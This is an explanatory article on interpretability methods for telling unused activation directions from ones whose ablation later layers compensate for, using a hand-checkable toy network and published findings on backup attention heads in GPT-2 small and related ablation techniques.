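# Telling unused activation directions from compensated ones in transformers

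## Why removing a direction can change nothing

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models. It converts text into long lists of numbers (activations), passes them through a stack of layers, and produces a score, called a logit, for each token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the activations do. One of its standard methods is ablation, in which researchers delete part of the activations while the model runs and look at the output. If the output gets worse, the deleted part mattered for that input. If the output stays the same, the model may still have used that part.

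If removing a direction doesn't change the model's output, the model may still have used it, because a later layer may have made up for the loss. In that case the model also had another route to the same answer. The difference between an unused direction and a compensated one matters for any method that relies on ablations. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) points out that circuit discovery (the search for the sub-network behind a behaviour), attribution and evaluations of unlearning all infer a component's contribution this way.

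*Interpretability without actionability* (2026), which tested several interpretability methods as ways to correct a language model's errors in detecting hazards, offers both disuse and compensation as explanations for interventions that had little or no effect. In one experiment, setting the activations of named concepts in a model called Steerling-8B to chosen values had minimal downstream effect. The paper attributes this to disuse, since 99.92% of the concept activations were below 0.01 and so added almost nothing to the representation. In another experiment, perturbing the activations at a single layer changed no outputs in any condition, which the paper attributes to compensation by later layers. That may be right, but a transformer's architecture permitting compensation doesn't show that it happened. The output would also have stayed the same if no later layer responded to the perturbation.

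### The residual stream and its directions

At each token position a transformer keeps one running vector, the residual stream. A layer consists of an attention block, whose several heads copy information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple units (neurons) that works on one position at a time. Each block computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the update at one layer as

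z_new = z_old + attention output + MLP output.

After the last layer, a normalisation step rescales the vector, and a matrix called the unembedding turns it into logits. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the stream as a shared communication channel. Anything an early component adds can affect the output directly, by staying in the running sum until the unembedding, or indirectly, by changing what later components add. Compensation is possible because both happen at once.

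A direction is a unit vector v in the space of activations. The component of an activation h along v is a single number, the projection h·v, and it measures how much of v there is in h. Directions don't have to line up with individual neurons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) has a typical recipe for finding one: average the residual-stream activations over prompts that a model ought to decline, average them over harmless prompts, and take the difference. To remove a direction, one subtracts the projection:

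h' = h − (h·v)v.

After this projection, h'·v is 0 and the components orthogonal to v are unchanged. The refusal study uses the operation to test whether its directions are relevant to refusal. It explicitly does not claim that they mediate refusal, which is a sensible limit for evidence from a projection.

### What goes in its place

An ablation can also replace the projection with a value other than zero. Mean ablation uses m, the average of h·v over some dataset, giving h' = h − (h·v − m)v. This keeps the typical amount of v and deletes only the variation around it. Resample ablation replaces m with the projection from another input, so the model receives a value it produces on a different text.

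The choice of replacement value matters. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, rate the mean as slightly more principled than zero, since zero has no special meaning for most activations. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, would keep zero for units that are zero by default, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder (an auxiliary network that splits activations into many mostly inactive parts). The mean can also be a value that never occurs in the model. Mueller repeats an example of Nanda's in which the activations of two neurons lie around a circle, so their mean is the empty centre. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the data determine how much each kind of ablation changes the signal, so different ablations of the same direction need not be equally strong.

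Resample ablation is a form of activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replaces a chosen activation with the saved one, and checks whether the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" change. The two prompts share their grammar and topic, so a change suggests that the activation carries something that depends on the landmark. Copying only the activation's projection onto v restricts the patch to one direction.

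Noising patches an activation from a corrupted prompt into a run on the clean prompt, which tests whether the clean value was necessary for the behaviour. Denoising patches a clean activation into a run on the corrupted prompt, which tests whether the clean value is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two experiments are not symmetric, and they give very different results in the toy network below.

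### Direct and total effects

The total effect of an intervention is the change in the output when everything downstream is free to respond. Ordinary ablation measures this. The direct effect is the change when every other component stays at the value it had in the original run, so that only the residual stream carries the change to the output. McGrath and colleagues take both definitions from the theory of causal inference. In the usual notation, do(Z = z') means that someone sets a variable Z to z' whatever its inputs dictate, and the definitions become

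- total effect = Y under do(Z = z') − Y in the original run,
- direct effect = Y under do(Z = z', everything else at its original value) − Y in the original run.

If the scale factor in a language model's final normalisation is held fixed, the logits are a sum of what each layer added, so running a component's output through the unembedding approximates its direct effect. McGrath and colleagues did this for whole attention and MLP layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, on prompts asking for facts. For most layers and prompts, ablation did less damage than the direct effect suggested, even though it also deprives later layers of an input.

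With the scale factor fixed, one can write the bookkeeping down exactly. Let u be the vector through which some output score reads the stream, let x be the activation at the point of intervention, and let g(x) be the sum of everything that later components add. Changing x by v then changes the score by

u·v + u·(g(x + v) − g(x)).

The total effect is the sum of the direct effect, u·v, and the response of the later components. It can therefore be zero because both terms are zero or because they cancel, as in −1 + 1.

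### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a residual stream with only three coordinates, h = (a, b, n), at a single token position. One neuron takes b − a as its input and applies a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. It adds the result to the a coordinate. The output reads the a coordinate and nothing else, so

y = a + ReLU(b − a).

No component takes n as input. Suppose every input in the observed distribution (the set of inputs used in the experiment) has a = b = n = 1. Then the neuron's input and output are always 0, and y is always 1.

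We can use the projection formula to remove one coordinate at a time before the neuron acts. Removing n changes nothing. Removing b lowers the neuron's input to −1, but the ReLU still gives 0 and y is still 1. Removing a subtracts 1 from the running sum and raises the neuron's input to 1, so the neuron adds 1 and y is still 1. Each ablation has zero total effect on these inputs, but for a different reason. The direction n is null. The direction a is compensated, because the neuron's response of +1 cancels its direct effect of −1. The direction b is a dormant backup, which has no effect while a is present but determines the output once a is removed.

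The table lists some interventions that distinguish them. Before each intervention, y is 1, and each entry is the value of y afterwards. The inputs a, b and n start at 1 unless a row specifies otherwise.

| Intervention | on a | on b | on n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove it together with a | – | 0 | 1 |
| Remove it together with b | 0 | – | 1 |
| Remove it and freeze the ReLU unit at its clean value, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
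| Raise it to 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Remove it on inputs with a = 1 and b = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove it on inputs with a = 0 and b = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Joint removal is probably the most familiar of these, but it requires knowing which partner to remove. Removing a and n together leaves y at 1, so someone who tried only that pair would learn nothing about b.

Freezing the neuron at its clean value reveals the effect of a, because only the direct effect remains. It can't reveal an effect of b, which reaches the output only through the neuron. Freezing the neuron is a simple form of path patching, in which an intervention reaches the output only along chosen connections. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching for a similar problem. Ordinary patching of a component A can't show whether A affects an output entirely through B, or affects it directly while B takes input from A and boosts or cancels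 the signal. The toy network has the second arrangement, since a reaches y directly and the neuron offsets changes in a.

Raising a coordinate to 2 distinguishes both a and b from n without changing a second coordinate or freezing anything. Since y is the larger of a and b, which start out equal, lowering one of them leaves y unchanged, but raising one increases it. Mueller recommends a similar test for real models, which is to inject a high activation into a component when it is inactive, as well as ablating it when it is active. In a real model, unlike the toy, a value well outside the natural range may set off computations that never run on ordinary text.

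Denoising is safer here if suitable inputs exist. Suppose a corrupted run has a = b = 0, so y is 0. Restoring either a or b to 1 brings y back to 1, while changing n does nothing. When a and b can only be 0 or 1, the toy network is an OR gate, which Heimersheim and Nanda use to show why noising and denoising differ. Noising just one input of an OR gate has no effect, but denoising just one does. The reverse is true for an AND gate, so denoising can also miss inputs that matter.

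Mean ablation would be useless here. On inputs where a is always 1, its mean is also 1, so replacing a with its mean changes nothing. Mean-ablating a and b together still leaves y at 1. An ablation can therefore also leave the output unchanged because it never changed the activation. Anyone reporting a null result should first check how far the intervention moved the projection.

The compensation in the toy is perfect only because a and b are equal. With a = 1 and b = 0.7, removing a lowers y from 1 to 0.7, so the neuron has restored 70% of the loss. Trained models behave more like this second case. McGrath and colleagues estimate that when they ablated whole attention layers in the middle of their model, later layers restored about 70% of the drop in the logit. Since 30% of a large effect is still visible, compensation in practice tends to shrink a component's measured effect without eliminating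 it. An effect of exactly zero is therefore more reason to suspect a null direction or a failed intervention than compensation, though it doesn't prove either.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model, y = x + f(x, u), where u is the input and x equals u in the intact network. They ask which functions f would leave y unchanged when x is removed. One is a function that gives 0 while x is intact and u once x has been deleted, which they call self-repair. The ReLU neuron above does this on inputs where a and b share a positive value. The other is f = −x, which they call erasure. Here y is 0 in the intact network because f cancels x, and it stays 0 after the removal because both terms are 0. In terms of direct effect plus response, both are cases of compensation. But the ReLU neuron was inactive before the removal, while the erasing unit was a counterweight, already opposing x in the intact network.

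### Null spaces, of weights and of behaviour

The null space of a matrix W is the set of vectors v with Wv = 0. If a layer first multiplies the activation h by W, then adding such a v to h makes no difference to the layer on any input, because W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh. We can find these directions from the weights alone.

However, a null space is specific to one component that reads the stream. In the toy network, the neuron reads the stream through the row (−1, 1, 0). The vector (1, 1, 0) lies in the null space of this row, because raising a and b by the same amount leaves b − a unchanged. But adding this vector still raises y, because the output reads a directly. If we stack the neuron's row on top of the output's row, (1, 0, 0), the null space shrinks to the n axis. In a real transformer, the stack would contain the input weights of every later head and neuron, as well as the unembedding.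 Even this guarantees only that the products Wv are zero. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, note that the individual multiplications inside W can still change. For the neuron above, adding (1, 1, 0) can change −1 + 1 to −2 + 2, which leaves the sum at 0.

Weight null spaces are also too strict for many purposes. A direction may pass through a matrix and then die at a ReLU, or it may matter only for kinds of text that the experiment doesn't include. Grant and colleagues therefore define a behavioural null space for an arbitrary function ψ and a set of activations X:

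N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for all x in X}.

If ψ is multiplication by W, this is the ordinary null space again, whatever X contains. Usually, though, ψ would be all the computation from some layer to the end of the model. Grant and colleagues use the definition to distinguish harmless interventions from ones that open up hidden pathways.

With this choice of ψ, the definition covers perfectly compensated changes as well as null ones. Let v be the change that removes a, which is (−1, 0, 0) on every input in the toy distribution. Then ψ(x + v) = 0 + 1 equals ψ(x) = 1 + 0, so v belongs to N(ψ, X). This holds beyond the toy example, because perfect compensation means that the direct effect and the response add up to zero on every x in X, which is the same condition as ψ(x + v) = ψ(x). No measurement of the final output on X can therefore distinguish perfectly compensated changes from null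 ones. Grant and colleagues describe the same limit when they note that a change that is null for everything after a layer can still alter what a particular later sublayer computes.

The working definitions therefore have to cover the computation between the direction and the output. A direction v is null on X if changes along it alter no relevant downstream computation on any input in X. It is compensated on X if removing it alters downstream computation, but the alterations largely cancel at the output. The first definition needs the word "relevant", and whoever makes the claim has to specify what it covers. In the toy example, removing b changes the neuron's input from 0 to −1 but leaves its output at 0, so someone who records only neuron outputs will miss the change.

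We can supply the missing information by choosing an earlier readout ψ or by enlarging the input set X. If ψ is the output of the ReLU neuron, removing a changes it from 0 to 1, so the change is no longer null. To see the effect of enlarging X, note that on the original inputs, adding a vector (s, t, r) gives y = 1 + max(s, t), so the vector is behaviourally null exactly when max(s, t) = 0. Including the input a = 1, b = 0 rules out (−1, 0, 0), which would lower y to 0 there. Including a = 0, b = 1 also rules out (0, −1, 0). The only null vectors left have s = t = 0 and any value of r, so they form the n axis. Three kinds of input are enough here because the network is tiny. A language model has too many possible contexts to test them all, so "null" always means null on the inputs tested.

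The condition that the larger of s and t must be 0 also means that the behavioural null space need not be a linear subspace, despite its name. A linear subspace would contain the negative of each of its members and the sum of any two. In the toy, a change of −1 along a is null, but a change of +1 is not. Removing a or b alone is null, but removing both, (−1, −1, 0), takes y to 0. The null set is a pair of half-planes that meet along the n axis, one with s = 0 and t at most 0, the other with t = 0 and s at most 0. Testing a handful of directions separately therefore can't show that the whole space they span is unused. Reports of any result should also include the size and sign of the intervention.

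N(ψ, X) concerns one fixed vector added to every x, whereas projection removal subtracts (x·v)v, which varies from input to input. In the toy distribution every input has the same a, so this difference disappears. On real text it remains, and the claim that an ablation had no effect is a claim about a range of displacements along v, one for each input. In a trained model the equality would also hold only approximately, so someone has to choose a tolerance.

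### Overdetermination and preemption

Single ablations rely on the reasoning that lawyers call the but-for test: A caused B if B would not have happened without A. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) opens with a well-known case in which this test fails. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so if hers had missed. Suzy's throw broke the bottle, even though the bottle would have broken without it. Philosophers call this preemption. If the two rocks had landed at the same moment, each with enough force to break the bottle, they would call it overdetermination. According to *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017), an overdetermining cause contributes to the effect without being necessary for it, while something blocks a preempted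 cause from contributing at all.

Mueller brought this vocabulary to interpretability. He treats backup heads, attention heads that take over when researchers ablate others, as a case of preemption. The toy network's b is also a case, because the neuron stays at 0 while a is 1 and nothing from b gets through. For overdetermination, Mueller describes two neurons that feed a third whose response levels off, so that either one alone pushes it nearly as high as both. A toy version is y = the smaller of 1 and a + b. This formula gives the same output as the ReLU network for all four combinations of a and b at 0 or 1, so no ablation that switches one or both between those values could distinguish the two networks by their output. They differ internally when a is removed while b is 1. In the ReLU network a neuron rises, while in the other network the sum drops from 2 to 1 and nothing compensates.

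Philosophers needed the same move to identify the cause in the bottle example. With variables only for "Suzy throws", "Billy throws" and "bottle shatters", the two children's roles are symmetrical, so the model needs extra variables for whose rock hits the bottle. Halpern's modified definition then lets us freeze other variables, but only at the values they actually had. If we freeze "Billy's rock hits" at no and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. Billy's throw was not, because no such freezing makes the outcome depend on it. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) builds on the same definition. In the toy network, the test amounts to freezing the ReLU unit at 0 and removing a, which brings y to 0. By Halpern's standard, a is therefore an actual cause of the output, while b and n are not. This correctly separates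 a from n, but it puts b in the same class as n, although only b can take over when a is removed. Identifying the actual causes on one input therefore doesn't show everything the network can do.

The toy also has the same structure as Mueller's example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards them, ducks, and survives. The hiker survives because they duck, and ducks because of the boulder, but would also have survived without the boulder. Likewise, y depends on the neuron and the neuron depends on a, but removing a doesn't change y. Mueller advises keeping such components in the analysis even when they have no effect on the output by themselves.

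Mueller writes that under preemption, simple ablation would find the main component and miss only the backup. This is true if the backup is partial, as it usually seems to be. If the backup is complete, as in the toy example, ablating either component alone changes nothing, so both go unnoticed. How often this happens in large models is unclear. As of 2024, Mueller knew of no demonstrated case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and he suspected that parallel causes mostly add up, so that each has its own measurable effect.

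One can detect preemption by ablating a component already known to matter and seeing which others gain influence. This method doesn't reveal overdetermination, and Mueller concludes that one may have to search over sets of components, which quickly requires too much computation. The search is harder for directions than for heads or neurons, which are finite in number, because any unit vector in the space is a candidate partner for the direction under study. Joint removal therefore has to start from some prior idea of where the second copy of the information might be.

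## Backup attention heads in GPT-2 small

The toy network was designed with a backup, but in a trained model researchers have to find the backups. The best-documented ones were discovered unexpectedly in GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter language model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model completes one kind of sentence. When they removed the attention heads that seemed to produce the answer, the model still produced it. Their experiments, like most later work on this example, studied whole heads rather than directions.

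### The task and the name movers

The task is indirect object identification. Each sentence introduces two people, mentions one of them again, and stops just before the recipient of a gift, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the margin, the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated name. Over 100,000 sentences, the margin averaged 3.56, and GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

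One can solve the task by listing the names, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads that roughly follows this procedure. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before, and others use this to steer later attention away from "John". At the last position, heads called name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it towards the output. The three main name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from 0.

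Wang and colleagues identified the name mover heads by path patching. They replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along the direct route to the logits, so the resulting drop in the margin measured the head's direct effect. To check that the heads copy names, they passed name tokens through a name mover's weights. The same name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of the name they attend to, and Wang and colleagues call these negative name movers.

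### Removing the name movers

Most types of head in the circuit came in several copies, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers. They mean-ablated all the known ones at once, replacing their outputs with averages over sentences with three unrelated names. These averages preserve the information that a name belongs in that position but not which name. The margin fell by only 5%, although one would expect it to collapse.

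Wang and colleagues then repeated the path patching in the damaged model and found new heads with direct effects on the margin. They called the eight with the largest effects "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of these behave much like name movers, two attend to both names equally and copy both, one favours the first "John", and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses. They guessed that the backups come from dropout, a technique that randomly sets activations to zero during training and so trains a model to tolerate missing parts, but they didn't test this.

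Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the removal with zero ablation, on sets of 96 prompts from a single template. The margin fell by 0.28 from 2.57, or about 11%. This is a larger share than the original 5%, but the ablation method and the prompts also differ. Their measurements of individual and joint removal show why the name movers looked dispensable:

| Heads removed | Sum of the individual drops in the margin | Drop after joint removal | Joint drop ÷ sum |
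|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.9 |

Removing either group of heads lowers the margin between the two names by about 0.3, and removing both lowers it by 1.30. For random sets of the same number of heads, the individual effects roughly add up. Even with all eleven heads removed, about half the margin remains, so other parts of the model can still distinguish the two names.

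Wang and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tested whether their circuit was complete. If a circuit contains everything the model uses, removing any set of its heads should affect the isolated circuit and the full model equally. Their circuit already included the eight backup heads, but they still found sets whose removal made their margins differ by up to 3.09, or 87% of the intact margin.

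Gong and colleagues also split the margin into the direct contributions of individual heads. In the intact model, the name movers contribute +2.52, the eight backups +0.57 and the other 133 heads −0.77. After the name movers are removed, the backups contribute +1.68 and the other heads +0.39. The backups therefore add 1.11 and the others add 1.17, so by this measure the backups supply only about half of the compensation. The other heads include the negative name movers, and the shift from negative to positive is consistent with some of them being counterweights in the intact model, but we can't confirm this from a total over 133 heads. Unlike b in the toy network, the backups are only partly dormant, since they already contribute to the margin in the intact model.

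### What noising and denoising can find

As in the toy network, removing either member of a redundant pair on its own may have no effect, so a method that discards every component whose individual removal has no effect would discard both.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, worked out how this affects automated searches for circuits. They study edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another's input, and classify the edges entering each component by how their effects combine. In an AND gate the receiving component needs all its inputs, in an OR gate any one is enough, and in an ADDER gate each input contributes its own share.

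Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run. It reveals every input of an AND gate, and also every input of an ADDER gate, because losing any one of them lowers the sum. For an OR gate with inputs A and B, the result depends on the search. A greedy search that corrupts A first discards it because the output doesn't change. The search then corrupts B while A is still corrupted, and keeps B because the output changes a lot. If it had started with B, it would have kept A instead. A search that uses gradients to estimate each edge's effect separately finds neither input.

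Denoising, the reverse of noising, reveals all the inputs of OR and ADDER gates but can miss inputs of AND gates. Chen and colleagues therefore run both searches and compare the results. Edges found only by noising belong to AND gates, edges found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and edges found by both belong to ADDER gates.

Chen and colleagues tested these labels on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small by removing either one or two edges into the same receiver. For supposed OR gates, removing one edge barely changed the model's output probabilities. For AND gates, removing one edge did about as much damage as removing two, and for ADDER gates, removing two did clearly more. The OR gates almost always joined heads with the same role in the circuit, which one would expect to be interchangeable. The labels depend on how many edges each search returns. If the noising search returns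 many more than the denoising search, some ADDER edges are labeled AND, so Chen and colleagues keep the two numbers equal.

Backup heads fit this scheme only partly, because denoising restores the activation that a component had in the clean run. Restoring an OR input that was active in that run brings the answer back. Restoring a dormant backup achieves little, because it was nearly inactive in the clean run, when the name movers were present. The same problem appears in the toy network. In a corrupted run with a = b = 0, restoring b to 1 brings the output back, but restoring the ReLU neuron's clean output, which is 0, does nothing. A backup head corresponds to the neuron, the part that compensates for a loss. Denoising is therefore better at finding overdetermination than preemption.

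### Patching and ablation give different answers

The choice between copying in an activation from another prompt and setting it to zero matters even without backups. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, explains the difference with a component that adds α(x)v to the residual stream on input x, where v is a fixed direction. If the output score changes by β for each unit of v, then

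- patching the component from prompt A into prompt B changes the score by β(α(A) − α(B)),
- zero-ablating it on prompt B changes the score by −βα(B).

Zero ablation removes a component's entire contribution on one prompt, while patching changes that contribution only by the difference between the two prompts. A component that contributes 5 on both prompts therefore has a large ablation effect but no patching effect.

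Khemais measured the effects of patching and ablation on the same circuits in a newer model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using five pairs of indirect-object prompts that swap the roles of the two people. For each pair, a greedy patching search over all attention heads and MLP blocks selected six components. Patching these from one prompt into the other restored at least 96% of the difference in the output for four pairs and 67% for the fifth. Khemais then zero-ablated the same six components. The ablation effect differed from the patching effect by 0.224 to 0.852, on a scale where full recovery by patching is 1.

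This gap doesn't measure self-repair, since the two formulas above produce a gap even when no component responds to any other. Comparing joint and separate ablation comes closer to measuring it. In the three of the five circuits that had both a head and an MLP block, Khemais ablated one of each, separately and together. The joint effect differed from the sum of the separate effects by 6.6% to 32.7% of their combined size. For one pair of prompts, the joint effect was smaller than the sum, which is the opposite of what a backup would cause. Khemais calls the results mixed, which seems right for one model and five pairs of prompts.

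### Conditional co-ablation, step by step

Gong and colleagues developed a method for finding backups when part of the circuit is known. The analyst supplies a primary set S, here the three name movers, and the method ranks all other heads by how much more they matter once S is removed.

1. Run the intact model and record its logits z₀ and its output probabilities p.
2. Zero-ablate each candidate head u by itself and record the change in the logits, d(u) = z₀ − z(u removed).
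3. Zero-ablate all of S together and record the new logits, z(S removed).
4. Zero-ablate each u together with S and record the further change, d(u given S) = z(S removed) − z(S and u removed).
5. Score each head by the growth in the size of its effect, E(d(u given S)) − E(d(u)).

A head that matters equally in both states scores 0, however important it is. A dormant backup scores above 0.

The size E has to turn a change in about 50,000 logits into one number. Gong and colleagues use

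E(d) = Σ pᵢ(dᵢ − m)², where m = Σ pᵢdᵢ,

averaged over the prompts. The sums run over the vocabulary, so E is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the probability that the intact model gives each token. If every logit rises by the same amount, the output probabilities don't change, and E is 0. If two tokens have probability ½ each and one logit rises by 1 while the other falls by 1, E is 1. A change of 1 in the logit of a single token with probability 0.01 gives only about 0.01.

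In matrix form, E is dᵀFd, where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ is the Fisher matrix of the output distribution, which describes how sensitive the distribution is to small changes in the logits. For a small change, half of E approximates the KL divergence between the old and new outputs, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Ablating a head isn't a small change, so E serves here only as a fixed scale for comparing changes.

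### Why the intact model isn't enough

The method needs two full passes over the candidates. Gong and colleagues justify the second one with a small constructed example, in which the logits are

z = z_base + (q + (1 − q)b)w.

The vector w is the push towards the right answer. The number q is 1 while the primary set is present and 0 once it is removed. The backup's activation b is 1. An irrelevant unit's activation n is also 1, but n doesn't appear in the formula.

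While q is 1, b is multiplied by 0, so setting b to 0 doesn't change the logits, and their gradient with respect to b is 0. The same is true of n. Because the two units also have the same activation, any score computed only from activation, gradient and single-ablation effect is the same for both. Once q is 0, the logits are z_base + bw, so removing the backup unit b subtracts all of w from them, while removing the irrelevant unit n still has no effect.

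This case is harder than the ReLU network, where raising b to 2 was enough to expose it. Here, changing b has no effect until the primary set is removed. However, the proof shows only that such pairs of units can exist, and it covers only scores built from a unit's own activation, gradient and ablation effect. It doesn't rule out finding backups in the intact model from the weights, attention patterns or correlations between heads.

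A second result describes what the extra pass measures. Define the interaction between u and one member s of the primary set as

I(u, s) = d(u and s) − d(u) − d(s),

which is what joint removal does beyond the two separate removals. A three-way interaction is whatever remains after subtracting all the single effects and pairwise interactions, and so on for larger sets. The effect of u after the removal of S is then exactly its effect in the intact model plus every interaction between u and some subset of S. With three name movers, that means three pairwise terms, three three-way terms and one four-way term.

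The identity holds in the toy network. Removing a or b alone has no effect and removing both has an effect of 1, so their interaction is 1, which is also the effect of removing b once a is gone. The identity doesn't assume linearity, because it only regroups the measured effects. Conditional co-ablation gets the sum of the interactions without computing each one, but terms of opposite sign can cancel, so a low score doesn't prove that u and S are independent.

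### How well it recovers the known backups

Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small, treating the eight documented backup heads among 141 candidates as the correct answers. They report the AUC, which is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen head from the rest. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Ranking method | What it uses | AUC |
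|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient method (AtP* with GradDrop) | Intact model | 0.665 |
| Size of effect after removal only | Model without name movers | 0.758 |
| Correlation with name movers' output size | Intact model | 0.93 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both states | 0.941 |
| Change in direct effect on the margin | Both states and the two names | 0.971 |

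Subtracting the effect each head already had in the intact model raises the AUC from 0.758 to 0.941. The Fisher weighting matters less, since a plain sum of squared logit changes reaches 0.905. A gradient method also improves, to 0.938, when it uses the difference between the two states, so the gain comes mainly from the comparison and not from how effects are measured. The ranking still has errors at the top, where only four of the first eight heads are documented backups.

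Gong and colleagues tested whether any sufficiently damaging removal would bring out the same heads. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the margin, size of the change in the output, and depth in the network. With these sets as S, the AUC fell to 0.40, slightly worse than chance. The backups all lie in the last three layers, so a preference for late heads could have inflated the original score, but the AUC is still 0.909 among the heads of those layers alone.

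Another possible artefact is LayerNorm, the normalisation step that rescales the stream before each block. Removing heads changes the scale factors, which amplifies or shrinks everything downstream. This is one known source of self-repair. Gong and colleagues recorded the scale factors in the intact model and reused them in the ablated runs, which raised the AUC to 0.983. The backups kept about 80% of their growth in effect, while the average growth of the other heads fell below zero. Rescaling therefore adds noise to the ranking but doesn't explain why the backups stand out.

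The strongest evidence that the recovered heads compensate for the ablated name movers comes from freezing them. Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and held selected heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that these heads couldn't respond to the ablation. Freezing the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation lowered the margin by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, although the random result varied a great deal. Freezing the eight documented backups lowered it by 0.57, only about half of the 1.11 by which their direct contribution had risen. This suggests that other components respond when these eight can't.

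A method can produce a larger loss from freezing without finding a better set of backups. Freezing the heads chosen by the best gradient method produced a loss of 1.36, though none of them were documented backups. Gong and colleagues therefore also removed their top eight heads along with the name movers, and compared the effect with that of removing the documented backups along with the name movers. The margins differed by 0.99 on average. Random sets of eight gave 1.24, so the advantage on this measure is modest, although they describe the result as a close match.

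### Other circuits, other models, and directions

Only this circuit has labelled backups, so evidence from other circuits has to be indirect. Gong and colleagues used four types of primary set in GPT-2 small, with three prompt forms for each. They compared each head's score with the loss from freezing that head after removing the primary set. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of 12 cases but averaged only 0.123. The score carries some information about repair in other circuits, but far less than one would expect from the AUC of 0.941.

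They also tested eight models outside the GPT-2 family, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, on random token sequences that occur twice in a row. Here S was a model's four strongest induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by looking up what followed last time. Removing ten further heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than removing ten random heads in all eight models, and more than removing the next ten induction heads in five of them. But the gradient method, which had scored only 0.665 on GPT-2 small, did just as well, with an average gain over random removal of 6.86 times, against 6.70 for conditional co-ablation. These results show that conditional co-ablation finds heads that matter, but not that it finds dormant backups better than scores computed on the intact model do.

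The analyst must supply the primary set, S. It needn't be complete, since one name mover is enough to reach an AUC of 0.94. Wrong heads do more harm than missing ones, and adding four from outside the circuit lowers the AUC to 0.74. For a behaviour that nobody has studied yet, the analyst must first find S, and self-repair makes this harder by shrinking the effects of the primary heads.

A simpler measure, shown in the last row of the table, scores 0.971 and beats conditional co-ablation on its main test. It ranks heads by how much each head's direct effect on the margin changes when the name movers are removed. Unlike conditional co-ablation, it needs labelled answers, in this case the right and wrong names. It also has an advantage on this test because it resembles the way Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups. Gong and colleagues built a second reference set of five weakly contributing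 heads, using only attention patterns, weights and direct effects in the intact model. On that set the two methods nearly tie, with the simpler measure at 0.985 and conditional co-ablation at 0.983.

For someone studying directions, the main restriction is that the tested units are heads. Gong and colleagues also ran the score on groups of MLP neurons, but only to check that the implementation works. Steps 1 to 5 would also make sense with projections in place of heads. But directions, unlike heads, can't all be listed, so the analyst would have to supply the candidates as well as S. Removing two directions v and w jointly also needs more care. If they aren't orthogonal, subtracting the projection onto v and then the projection onto w generally puts some of v back, so the analyst has to remove the whole plane they span.

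### Removing two streams and restoring one

Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, use a different joint-removal design, which they borrowed from genetics. They remove two units, measure the damage, and then restore one of the two. Their units are whole residual streams. They trained a 781-million-parameter model with an architecture that carries four parallel streams instead of one and mixes them with learned weights. At a given layer they set streams i and j to zero and measured the KL divergence from the intact output, with the mixing weights frozen. They then put back the stored values of stream i and computed

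recovery = 1 − (KL with only j removed) ÷ (KL with both removed).

Restoring stream 0 while stream 2 stayed at zero recovered 80.6% of the damage on average across layers, and restoring stream 2 instead recovered 74.8%. Peng and colleagues conclude that streams 0 and 2 are redundant. The results for streams 1 and 3 were less even. Restoring stream 3 recovered 82.4%, and restoring stream 1 recovered 66.6%. The activations in both pairs were fairly similar, so measuring similarity alone wouldn't have revealed the difference.

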